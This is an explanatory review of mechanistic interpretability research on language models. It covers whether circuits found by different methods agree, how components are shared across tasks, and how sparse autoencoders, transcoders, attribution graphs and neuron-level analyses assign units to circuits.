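For IOI, the evidence points more towards weak criteria. The search rewarded a circuit for ranking one name above another, and the three-edge path shows that very little computation may be enough to get most of these rankings right. Results from Edge Pruning support this. When Chen and colleagues trained its masks only to give the right answer on IOI, the lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6%. When they trained the masks to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest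 overlap was 34%. The second set of circuits was somewhat larger (499 edges on average against 320), but random sets of edges of either size would hardly overlap.

Chen and colleagues suggest instead that the overlap is higher because matching the whole distribution forces circuits to keep edges unrelated to the task. They may well be right, in which case the stricter criterion partly tests something broader than the task. Still, the number of acceptable circuits evidently depends on how much of the model's behaviour a circuit has to reproduce, and even the stricter criterion left most edges in dispute.

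### When two circuits are the same

Researchers also disagree about what makes two circuits "the same". Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Bayat Makou and colleagues treat circuits as one mechanism if they can replace each other and use interchangeable internal representations. Two copies of one algorithm in separate groups of neurons would be two explanations under the first definition and could be one mechanism under the second. The first definition is stricter, and it suits someone who wants to disable a behaviour by removing parts, because a copy left in place would keep working. Someone who only wants to predict the model's answers can ignore where the algorithm is.

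Under either definition, equal accuracy is too weak a standard for treating two circuits as the same, because XOR shows that different algorithms can give identical answers. Requiring identical edges is too strict, since even circuits found by repeated runs of one method would fail. A reasonable standard between these would require two circuits to compute the same intermediate values and make the same mistakes. For IOI, one could take the signal that marks the repeated name in one circuit, insert it at the corresponding stage of the other, and check whether the second circuit completes the task correctly.

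Bayat Makou and colleagues did something similar between prompts, replacing the residual stream at the final position with its value from a prompt in another frequency band. The four larger models then gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. However, the reported results come from the layer where the swap worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models and a late one in the other two. By then the residual stream largely determines the output, so the model would give the other prompt's answer regardless of how it had computed that answer. The transfer of edges between bands is stronger evidence that the circuits work alike.

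The two studies also don't show that different circuits tend to fail on the same prompts. In the four larger models, pairs of copying circuits were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of examples. But their average accuracies ranged from 88% to 96%, and circuits that accurate would agree on roughly 79–92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. Mahale's finding that IOI circuits succeed and fail on different sentences therefore conflicts less with the copying results than the two studies' conclusions suggest.

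The studies also differ in almost every setting that could affect the number of circuits.

| | Chen and colleagues | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | GPT-2 small | Five Pythia models |
| Main task | IOI, with both name orders | Copying a word from a repeated sequence |
| Search | Learned masks with an overlap penalty | ACDC, with no penalty |
| Value on excluded edges | Zero | Value from a corrupted prompt |
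| Target of the search | The right choice between two names | The full model's probabilities for all tokens |

The choice of model probably matters least. When Chen and colleagues repeated the IOI search in Pythia-160M, 20 circuits together used 11,470 different edges and shared only 39, although their average accuracy was lower, at 80%. The task is likely to matter more. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose copying because it requires the same computation regardless of the words. IOI circuits differ with the order of the names, so a search on sentences with mixed name orders may combine more than one route.

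The value given to excluded edges greatly affects the size of the circuits and how much they agree, even when the model, task and search method stay the same. In the ACDC runs that varied only the order of the heads, 29% of all the edges found appeared in every run when excluded edges carried values from corrupted prompts. When excluded edges carried zeros instead, this share fell to 4%, and the average circuit grew from 353 edges to 2,195.

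No study has yet combined the two approaches. One could run the overlap-penalised search on the copying task, test whether the resulting circuits work on each other's frequency bands, and then remove them from the model one at a time and together. If the behaviour continued after removing either circuit alone but stopped after removing both, that would be good evidence for separate mechanisms. If removing either one stopped the behaviour, as in every removal test so far, the circuits would more likely depend on a common part whose importance a count of shared edges understates.

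## Components shared by several tasks

A component is necessary for a task if removing it lowers performance on that task, and specific to the task if removing it lowers performance more on that task than on others. A component may be necessary without being specific. The first MLP block of GPT-2 small is a likely example. It is necessary for IOI, but every token passes through it on the way to the later layers, so removing it would probably lower performance on other tasks too.

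Suppose removing an early block lowers accuracy by 60 points on each of three tasks, while removing a certain head lowers it by 40 points on the first task and by 5 on the other two. The block matters more to the first task, but its specificity (the drop on that task minus the drop on the others) is 60 − 60 = 0, against 40 − 5 = 35 for the head. The researcher has to test other tasks to find this difference. Comparing the block and the head with random components would not reveal it, because removing either one usually does far more damage than removing a random component.

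### Reuse as evidence of a shared algorithm

Researchers first took shared components as a sign that two tasks use the same algorithm. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick reported in 2024 that GPT-2 medium largely reuses its IOI circuit for a task about coloured objects, with 78% of the attention heads in common. In the same year, Lan, Torr and Barez found that related sequence-continuation tasks relied on a common sub-circuit. Li and Subramani (2026) review this work in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* and object that these comparisons cannot distinguish a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. To make that distinction, researchers need to include tasks with little in common in the comparison.

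### Consistency and specificity across six tasks

Li and Subramani used two-digit addition, Boolean expressions such as "true and (false or true)", IOI, the multiple-choice colour task MCQA, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a collection of multiple-choice science questions. Their five main models, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, have 2.6 to 4 billion parameters.

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored all heads and MLP blocks with EAP-IG or RelP and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consists of the components that appeared in at least half of these single-prompt circuits. They then did the same with individual MLP neurons. They calculated three quantities, using 200 further prompts per task for the ablations:

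- reuse is the average share of a single-prompt circuit that belongs to the task's circuit
- necessity is the accuracy after zeroing a random set of the same size, minus the accuracy after zeroing the circuit, divided by the model's normal accuracy
- the specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is zeroed, minus the average loss when the other five tasks' circuits are zeroed

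| Units and scoring method | Reuse (median) | Necessity (mean) | Specificity gap (mean, in points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent across prompts but hardly specific to their tasks. Removing another task's circuit did about as much damage as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits were much more task-specific, but few of their neurons recurred across prompts.

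The size of the EAP-IG circuits explains much of the first result. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and an average single-prompt circuit contained 20 to 24 of them, depending on the task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits contained 17 to 28 of the model's 28 blocks. Removing most of a model's MLP blocks would leave it able to do few tasks, whichever task the circuit came from. The necessity scores are also hard to interpret, because the random set should contain as many MLP blocks as the circuit, but the addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains 24 of the 26, which leaves only two to choose from.

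The shared blocks seem to do more than add a constant output. Li and Subramani repeated the tests with mean ablation, replacing each block's output with its average over the target task's corrupted prompts. This preserves the block's constant output on that task, yet necessity stayed high and the EAP-IG gap was only 1.6 points. The same blocks therefore probably carry different information on different tasks, and splitting them into features might reveal the differences.

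The scoring method changed the component circuits more than the task did. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23.

High reuse is also weak evidence that a model has learned a method for the task. Across training checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, reuse peaked within the first 32 billion of about 4 trillion tokens and then declined. For most of training, the model's accuracy on addition, MCQA and the ARC questions was close to chance.

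### What is left after removing the shared part

The mechanism specific to a task might lie in the components that other tasks' circuits lack. To test this, Li and Subramani split each pair of component circuits into the components they share and those found in only one. For this test, they defined circuits more strictly, keeping only components that appeared for every prompt.

Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components found only in one task's circuit generally damaged the other tasks at least as much as that task. For IOI, Boolean logic and MCQA, removing these task-specific components did little more damage than removing random ones. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy when its task-specific components were removed, while the other tasks lost 25% on average.

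Li and Subramani suggest that the components outside the shared part are either errors of the scoring method or relevant parts that cannot support the task alone. Removing them does not show which explanation is correct. If they are errors, a different scoring method should select different components. If they are relevant but insufficient, restoring them with the shared part should improve performance more than restoring the shared part alone.

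### Combining circuits

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, asked whether combining circuits produces new abilities. They trained a 58-million-parameter model on ten string operations, such as copying, reversing and repeating. For each operation, they used a mask to select a circuit of individual activations and replaced the rest with averages. The circuits for the six single-string operations kept 13–20% of the activations and performed their own operations correctly 86–99% of the time.

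Circuits for similar operations shared many activations. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its end symbols and moving its first symbol to the end each kept 16% of the activations and overlapped by 36–42%, whereas random sets of that size would overlap by about 9%. But overlap did not predict whether a circuit could perform another circuit's task. The repeat circuit contained 42% of the copy circuit and copied strings correctly 90% of the time, while the reverse circuit contained 57% of it and never did.

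Mondorf and colleagues then combined circuits by taking their union, which contains every activation found in either circuit. The table shows the accuracy of the repeat circuit, the reverse circuit and their union. The echo operation copies a string and doubles its last symbol.

| Operation | Repeat circuit | Reverse circuit | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| Echo | 6% | 0% | 78% |
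| Repeat | 86% | 0% | 69% |
| Reverse | 12% | 96% | 10% |

The union could echo strings, which neither circuit could do reliably alone. But it almost lost the ability to reverse them, even though it contained the whole reverse circuit. One likely reason is that activations outside the union were set to their averages from the repeat task, while the reverse circuit was found using averages from the reverse task. Combining the swap and reverse circuits similarly raised accuracy on moving the first symbol to the end to 33%, from 7% and 0% for the separate circuits, but lowered accuracy on swapping from 94% to 60% and on reversing from 96% to 45%.

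Mondorf and colleagues see the new abilities as a sign of some modularity. The losses are evidence against a stronger form of modularity, in which the union of two circuits would keep the abilities of both. The model was also small and trained only on these operations, which are closely related by design.

### Skill paths

In *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to subtract everything in a circuit that does not belong to the skill under study. They analyze GPT-2 small in terms of paths, which are chains of components that pass information from layer to layer.

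An MLP block normally mixes the paths that run through it, because its response to two inputs together differs from the sum of its responses to each. If the block computes min(x, 1) and two heads each supply 1, the joint output is 1, while the separate outputs add up to 2. Chen and colleagues treat the separate outputs as components and add a compensation term, here −1. The total then matches the model exactly, but the interaction in that term does not belong to any path.

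They next find circuits for the original prompts and for two altered versions of each. For example, GPT-2 small continues "Generate a question with a" with "question", which may be due to induction, the skill of repeating what followed a word earlier in the text. The self text keeps only the last token, to reveal what the model would predict from that token alone. The background text is altered to reveal the effects of other skills that the prompt involves. The score of a path is

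skill effect = (number of prompts with the path in the original circuit but in neither altered circuit) / (number of all prompts)

Paths above a threshold are called skill paths. The procedure subtracts what a prompt shares with its own altered versions. It does not subtract what different skills share, so their skill paths can overlap, and many overlapped more than the original circuits did. The table gives the results with ACDC. In-context learning here means following the pattern of solved examples in the prompt.

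| Pair of skills | Overlap of ordinary circuits | Overlap of skill paths |
|---|---|---|
| Induction and previous token | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| In-context learning and previous token | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| In-context learning and induction | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Year completion and previous token | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| Year completion and induction | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Year completion and in-context learning | 0.11 | 0.11 |

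Chen and colleagues conclude that complex skills include simpler ones. They report an overlap of 0.74 between the induction and previous-token skills, defined as the share of induction edges that also occur in the previous-token skill. Inclusion would instead require a large share of previous-token edges to occur in the induction skill. The definition may be reversed, because 74% of the induction skill's 466 paths is 345, more than the 325 paths in the previous-token skill. This check is not conclusive because the overlap counts edges, not paths.

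Removing the paths of any one skill reduced accuracy to 8% or less on the prompts for every skill tested, compared with 18–30% after removing 500 random paths. This shows that the paths are necessary, but not that they are specific to one skill. The test did not include year completion. Measuring year completion after removing the induction paths would be more informative, since the two skills' paths barely overlap.

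### The choice of comparison task

Measured specificity depends on the tasks used for comparison. The two ARC sets come from the same benchmark, and their neuron circuits overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56, while no other pair exceeded 0.19. Suppose the score on the easy ARC questions falls by 60 points when their own circuit is removed, by 50 when the challenge circuit is removed, and by 20 when any one of the other four is removed. The average loss from the other circuits is (50 + 4 × 20)/5 = 26, so the specificity gap is 60 − 26 = 34. The gap would be 40 if the challenge set were left out of the comparison, and 10 if it were the only comparison.

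The choice of comparison task also determines which part of the mechanism counts as specific. A model needs some knowledge of science and a way to choose an answer letter to solve an ARC question. MCQA also requires choosing a letter, so subtracting its circuit would tend to remove the components for that step and leave those for science knowledge. Subtracting the addition circuit would tend to leave both sets of components. Researchers who report that a component is specific to a task therefore need to say which other tasks they tested.

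### Whether shared components are members

Some researchers hold that a shared component belongs to every circuit that needs it, because a circuit is usually required to be faithful. Li and Subramani add that models may generalise by reusing components, in which case the shared part deserves study in its own right. Others hold that a circuit should contain only what distinguishes its task. Chen and colleagues want to isolate the target skill for this reason, and Li and Subramani also argue that if the same circuit is found for every task, it explains little about any one of them.

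The evidence favours including shared components. The parts unique to a task's circuit usually contributed little when tested separately, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that skill paths cannot reproduce the model's output. A circuit limited to those unique parts would therefore fail the ordinary test of faithfulness. It is more useful to label each component by how specific it is to the task than to exclude the shared ones.

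Whether shared components count as members of a circuit affects how researchers name a head's function. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three heads) appeared in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. Head 15.18 (head 18 of layer 15) directed 34% of its attention to the digits in addition, 47% to the truth values in Boolean logic and 47% to the names in IOI. A researcher who had studied only IOI might have called it a name head. If shared components count as members, a better description is that the head attends to the words that matter for the task. Excluding them leaves the head out of the IOI circuit, although the model may need it to find the names. The broader description is tentative because it is based on attention in 16 prompts per task, which does not show what the head writes to the residual stream.

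Necessity alone is a poor guide to which components to remove when disabling one behaviour without harming others. Removing a circuit of heads and MLP blocks would probably damage unrelated tasks as much as the target task. Removing a neuron circuit is more selective but still has side effects. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a task's own neuron circuit eliminated all accuracy on addition and 55–72% of accuracy on MCQA and the ARC sets. Removing another task's neuron circuit still eliminated 26–31% of accuracy on these four tasks. Removing a neuron circuit can also fail to disable the target behaviour. Removing the IOI circuit did not change IOI accuracy, perhaps because the neuron analysis leaves out attention heads or because the neurons that select the name differ between prompts.

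## Assigning neurons to features and features to circuits

An attention head or MLP block often has several functions, and a circuit made of such components may not show which function matters to a task, so researchers look for smaller units. The neurons inside MLP blocks are an obvious choice, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers now describe a model's activations in terms of learned features instead. They must then decide both how neurons combine into features and which features belong to the circuit.

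### Three features in two neurons

Superposition is a common explanation for polysemantic neurons. As *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes it, a model represents each concept as a direction in its activations, and these directions overlap slightly, so the model can store more concepts than it has neurons.

Suppose two neurons store three features, A, B and C, and their activations can be negative. The table shows the activations when one feature is present.

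| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can read a feature by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching number in that feature's row of the table, adding the results and setting any negative total to zero. When only B is present, the reading for B is (−0.5)² + 0.87², or about 1. The readings for A and C are both −0.5, which become 0. The two neurons therefore store all three features without error if only one is present at a time. If A and B are both present, the two activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and A and B each read as only 0.5, so superposition works best for features that rarely occur together.

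Each neuron helps represent more than one feature. Setting neuron 1 to zero erases A and reduces the readings for B and C from 1 to 0.75. Setting neuron 2 to zero leaves A intact but makes B and C indistinguishable, because either one then gives a reading of 0.25 for B and 0.25 for C. An ablation test would therefore show that neuron 1 matters to a task that uses any of the three features, but not which feature the task uses.

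### Replacing neurons with learned features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find such directions. It converts a list of activations x into a longer list of feature activations f, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the original list from them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the two steps as

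f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first step is the encoder, which decides how active each feature is, and σ keeps these values from being negative. The second is the decoder, in which each feature has a fixed direction that it adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, S penalises having many or strongly active features, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. TopK autoencoders instead keep only the k most active features on each input. In the two-neuron example, an autoencoder with three features could learn the three rows of the table, one per feature.

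A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it takes the input of an MLP block and is trained to reproduce the block's output. It therefore approximates a step of computation, whereas an SAE describes the activations at one point in the model. Researchers can use transcoders to trace how features before an MLP block affect features after it.

Learned features make part of the assignment problem easier, since few are active at once and many respond to something a person can name. But unlike neurons, they depend on how a researcher trained the autoencoder as well as on the model. The researcher chooses the number of features (the dictionary size), the sparsity, the training data and the random seed before searching for a circuit, and each choice can change which features are available as members.

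### Features that split, combine or absorb one another

Features often become narrower as the dictionary grows, which researchers call feature splitting. A feature for mathematics might split into one for algebra and one for geometry. Chanin and colleagues found a split in an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, where one feature responded to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L". A spelling circuit would then contain two features where a smaller dictionary might have given one. Either description can be useful, depending on how much detail the researcher wants.

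Larger dictionaries can also combine concepts. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every coloured shape, but each description needs two of them. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination such as "blue square", needs only one per description. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combined features even if the model treats colour and shape separately.

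Absorption is harder to notice. It can occur when one concept always comes with another, as the word "short" always starts with "s". An ideal dictionary would use two features for this word, one for "short" and a general one for "starts with S". But the autoencoder can add the "starts with S" direction to its "short" feature and leave the general feature inactive. If the two directions are perpendicular and each have strength 1, the ideal description has a total activation of 1 + 1 = 2, while one combined feature needs only √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstruct the word perfectly, so the penalty on total activation favours absorption.

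Chanin and colleagues found this case in Gemma-2-2B. Feature 6510 in one autoencoder responded to most tokens that start with "s", but not to "short", which activated feature 1085 instead. To test whether feature 1085 also carried the spelling information, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that identifies the "starts with S" direction in the activations. Feature 1085 pointed in that direction about a fifth as much as feature 6510 did, but it was about five times as active on "short" as feature 6510 was on other words, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating feature 1085 strongly affected the model's ability to spell the word, and this effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" direction from the feature.

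A circuit for spelling "short" would therefore include the feature labelled "short" and exclude the more general one labelled "starts with S". For most other words beginning with "s", the circuit would include the general feature. This difference may come entirely from the dictionary, even though it looks like a change of mechanism. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds for Gemma-2-2B, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because they counted only cases in which one feature completely replaced the general one.

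### Whether a larger dictionary finds the basic units

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the model's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit can be divided further). They tested completeness and atomicity, mainly using eight autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2 small, whose dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 features.

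To test completeness, Leask and colleagues moved features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. They classified each feature by its cosine similarity to the smaller autoencoder's features, a measure that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Features with a similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller autoencoder usually reduced the error, so they added information that it lacked. When the smaller autoencoder had 768 features and the larger had 1,536, 657 of the larger one's features (43%) were below this threshold. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller autoencoder's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger one's was 0.29 higher.

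"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether features can be broken into simpler ones. It trained a second autoencoder, called a "meta-SAE", on the feature directions of an autoencoder with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE learned 2,304 simpler directions and described each original direction as a combination of about four of them. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with "E". When GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

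The results for completeness are stronger than those for atomicity. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so the simpler features missed much of what the larger ones contained. Even if a direction can be divided into parts, the model may not use them separately. The meta-SAE was also trained to produce sparse descriptions, so its units may be combinations too.

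### Repeating the training with another seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether the learned features are unique by changing only the random seed. They trained two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each on the same MLP block of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They then used an algorithm to pair the features one-to-one so that the total similarity was as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions both paired it with the same feature, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

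Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% were in Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features. Training more autoencoders slowly increased the share of features with a match. With nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. It was also higher for autoencoders with an ordinary sparsity penalty than for TopK ones.

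Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A clear meaning is therefore weak evidence that another training run would find the same feature. As a result, two researchers could use the same model, prompts and search method but have different lists of candidates for a circuit.

A matching threshold of 0.7 is also strict for groups of related features. Suppose one autoencoder describes a three-dimensional subspace with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The highest cosine similarity between the two sets is 0.67, so no feature has a match, although both sets span the same subspace.

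Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, argue that much of the disagreement is of this kind. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable features differed from run to run but occupied a similar lower-dimensional region.

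The 75% figure does not contradict the results of Paulo and Belrose. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and did not require both directions to give the same match. They also used a different model and smaller dictionaries, and dictionary size affects agreement.

They next tested how much the unstable features matter. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number made up for unstable features being active less often. Many unstable features responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. These results are reassuring for circuits of broad behaviours, but the test averaged over general text, so an unstable feature for a word fragment could still be important to a spelling task.

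If the disagreement comes from different descriptions of the same region, a researcher could assign the whole region to a circuit instead of assigning its features individually. The membership list would be more reproducible but less detailed. In the three-dimensional example, the researcher could conclude that the region matters but could not tell which of the two sets of directions the model uses.

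### Replies from October 2026

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. The autoencoders reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference with much less data than their features needed to settle. In one set of autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, the share of features with a strict one-to-one match in the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million.

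Good reconstruction is therefore not enough to justify a claim about an individual feature. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data eventually agree, but only if training succeeds and all the best possible dictionaries contain the same features. The results on different seeds cast doubt on the second condition.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue the opposite. They assume that a model has a unique set of basic features, and prove that under certain conditions autoencoders of increasing size recover more and more of them, starting with the most common. A small dictionary's features should then reappear in every larger one. They tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers for uses such as search. About 70% of the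 directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had matches in all five larger sizes. Between 26% and 59% of features also matched across dictionaries trained on different data.

These results are good evidence against the view that larger dictionaries simply divide all the old features into narrower ones. They are less informative about whether most features in a large dictionary are stable, because the persistent 70% is about 2,900 features, which would make up only 2% of the largest dictionary. Peng and colleagues also studied the final output of embedding models, not the internal activations of models that generate text, so their findings may not apply to features in circuits.

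Peng and colleagues disagree with Chanin and colleagues about whether scale solves absorption. They found that some general features, such as one for words starting with "a", got worse as the dictionary grew but recovered at the largest sizes. However, their larger dictionaries also allowed more features to be active at once, up to 128 instead of 32. When they used the same limit for the smaller dictionaries, the temporary decline disappeared. The number of active features may therefore explain the recovery better than dictionary size does. That would fit Chanin and colleagues' finding that stronger sparsity makes absorption more common, although Chanin and colleagues doubt that adjusting sparsity can remove the problem entirely.

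### From features to an attribution graph

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic developed the best-known method for building circuits from learned features. The method, described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), produces an attribution graph, which shows how features affect one another and the output on a single prompt. The researchers applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models.

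They first train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Replacing the model's MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model, whose attention heads still work normally. For the 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, and the replacement model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

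A replacement model that differs from the original on half of such prompts is a doubtful basis for explaining it. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model with two corrections:

1. They add the difference between each MLP block's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction. Each difference appears in the graph as an error node.
2. They freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, at their values from the original run. They do the same for the divisors in layer normalisation.

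The local model's activations and output match the original model's exactly because Ameisen and colleagues built it that way, so the match is not evidence that the features reproduce the original mechanism. They test that separately by changing features and checking whether the original model responds as the graph predicts. They report that the responses generally agree with the predictions in direction, with some deviations.

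Once the attention patterns and divisors are fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum. The edge from source feature s to target feature t has the weight

A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

where a_s is the activation of s and w is the strength of the connection. For example, a source with an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.6 contributes 1.2. If another feature contributes −0.3 and an error node 0.5, the target's total input is 1.4.

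### What attribution graphs leave unassigned

The error node in this example supplies 0.5 of the target's input, but the graph does not show the source of that amount because error nodes have no incoming edges. An error node can be necessary to the output, which is a reason to include it in the circuit, even if it has no interpretable role. Leaving it out makes the circuit simpler, but the circuit then explains less of the computation.

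Because the method freezes attention patterns, the graph also leaves out why heads attend where they do, though it accounts for the information they move between positions. In one example, the model correctly completed the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", producing "DAG" after the opening "N". The graph showed paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the answer, but very little influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affected the attention patterns.

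For IOI, the same limitation would probably hide much of what the S-inhibition heads do, since they work by redirecting the name movers' attention. The graph would show the name being copied but not why the name movers attended to it. The heads are also not separate nodes. Each edge sums the effects of all the paths between two features, which may run through several heads, so the graph does not directly list the heads in the circuit.

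The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune it to the nodes and edges that most influence the output, which typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and 80% of the explained behaviour. Parekh (2026) points out in *CIRCUS* that different pruning thresholds produce different circuits from the same graph.

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers manually group features that have similar meanings or roles and draw each group as one box. The acronym diagram, for example, has a box for features that promote "DAG". Grouping can undo some of the effects of feature splitting, and a group may be more reproducible than its individual features. But researchers have to decide how similar two features must be to belong in the same group, and they could reasonably disagree. A label that fits the group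 may also be wrong for some of its members.

Later work has addressed some of these gaps. In July 2025 Anthropic researchers extended the graphs to attention by dividing each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each of the two positions. The graphs can now include effects that frozen attention had left out, but they still contain error nodes, and researchers still have to choose the groups. Anthropic also released an open-source library for building the graphs so that others can repeat the analysis. Parekh used public transcoders for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.

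### Dividing up the weights

Another approach divides the model's weights instead of its activations. Researchers look for pieces that add up to the original weights, where the model needs only a few of them to process any one input. A piece belongs to the circuit for a prompt if the model needs it for that prompt. Because the pieces come from the model's own weights, the method doesn't rely on a separate network that might compute something different from the model.

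The better way to divide a layer into pieces can depend on the data as well as the weights. For example, a layer that copies its two inputs has a weight matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). It can be divided into one piece that copies the first input and another that copies the second, or into one piece that handles the average of the two inputs and another that handles their difference. Both pairs add up to the same matrix. If only one input is nonzero at a time, the first division needs one piece per prompt and the second needs two. If the inputs are always equal, the first division needs both pieces, while the second needs only the piece for the average.

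Attribution-based parameter decomposition uses gradients to estimate which pieces of a network's parameters matter on each input, and trains the pieces so that the most important ones are enough to reproduce the output. Stochastic parameter decomposition, which was easier to scale, learns how far each piece can be removed without changing the output, and tests this by removing random amounts during training. In early tests on toy models with known mechanisms, both methods largely recovered those mechanisms. These tests are weaker evidence about language models, where there are no known mechanisms to check the results against. The stochastic method also produces very small pieces, which researchers must still combine into larger mechanisms, much as users of attribution graphs must group features.

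### Training sparse models and using plain neurons

Researchers can instead change the model so that its ordinary parts are easier to assign. Gao and colleagues trained models with few nonzero weights, so each neuron or head has only a few connections. A circuit then consists of the model's own neurons, heads and remaining connections rather than features from a dictionary. These smaller circuits are easier to examine in full, but other circuits of the same size may pass the same tests. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, sparse training did not reliably make circuits agree across templates. Researchers who use this method also explain a newly trained model, not an existing one.

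The simplest alternative is to return to ordinary neurons. Yavuz describes an essay in which Goodfire argues that many MLP neurons are already interpretable. In its *Lion King* example, removing the 18 chosen neurons reduced the probability of the correct answer, "Scar", to 0.24, while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found small sets of neurons that encode the intermediate steps in questions that require finding a city's state and then that state's capital. Changing these neurons changed the answer.

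Neurons have a clear advantage for reproducibility because two researchers who study the same model start with the same candidates, whereas an autoencoder's features depend on its seed and dictionary size. Using neurons also removes the need to train an autoencoder and introduces no reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their method can give useful results with neurons in place of transcoder features, but they found transcoders worth the extra work because they produced smaller circuits that were easier to interpret.

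Using neurons does not remove superposition. In the two-neuron example, a researcher could correctly find that neuron 1 matters and still not know whether the model was using A, B or C. A group of neurons may help, because the pattern across the group can identify the feature, but then the researcher has to decide which neurons belong. Yavuz notes that Goodfire's public account does not explain how Goodfire chose the number 18. In his own experiments, separate subsets of a chosen group could often change the same answer. Li and Subramani found that neuron circuits also vary greatly from prompt to prompt.

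### Whether feature circuits are more nearly unique

Circuits of features might be more nearly unique than circuits of heads, since a feature with one function should be easier to assign than a head with several. The studies of dictionaries do not test this, because they compare lists of available features, not the circuits that researchers build from them. Bayat Makou and colleagues do not test it either, because they compared only circuits of heads and MLP blocks.

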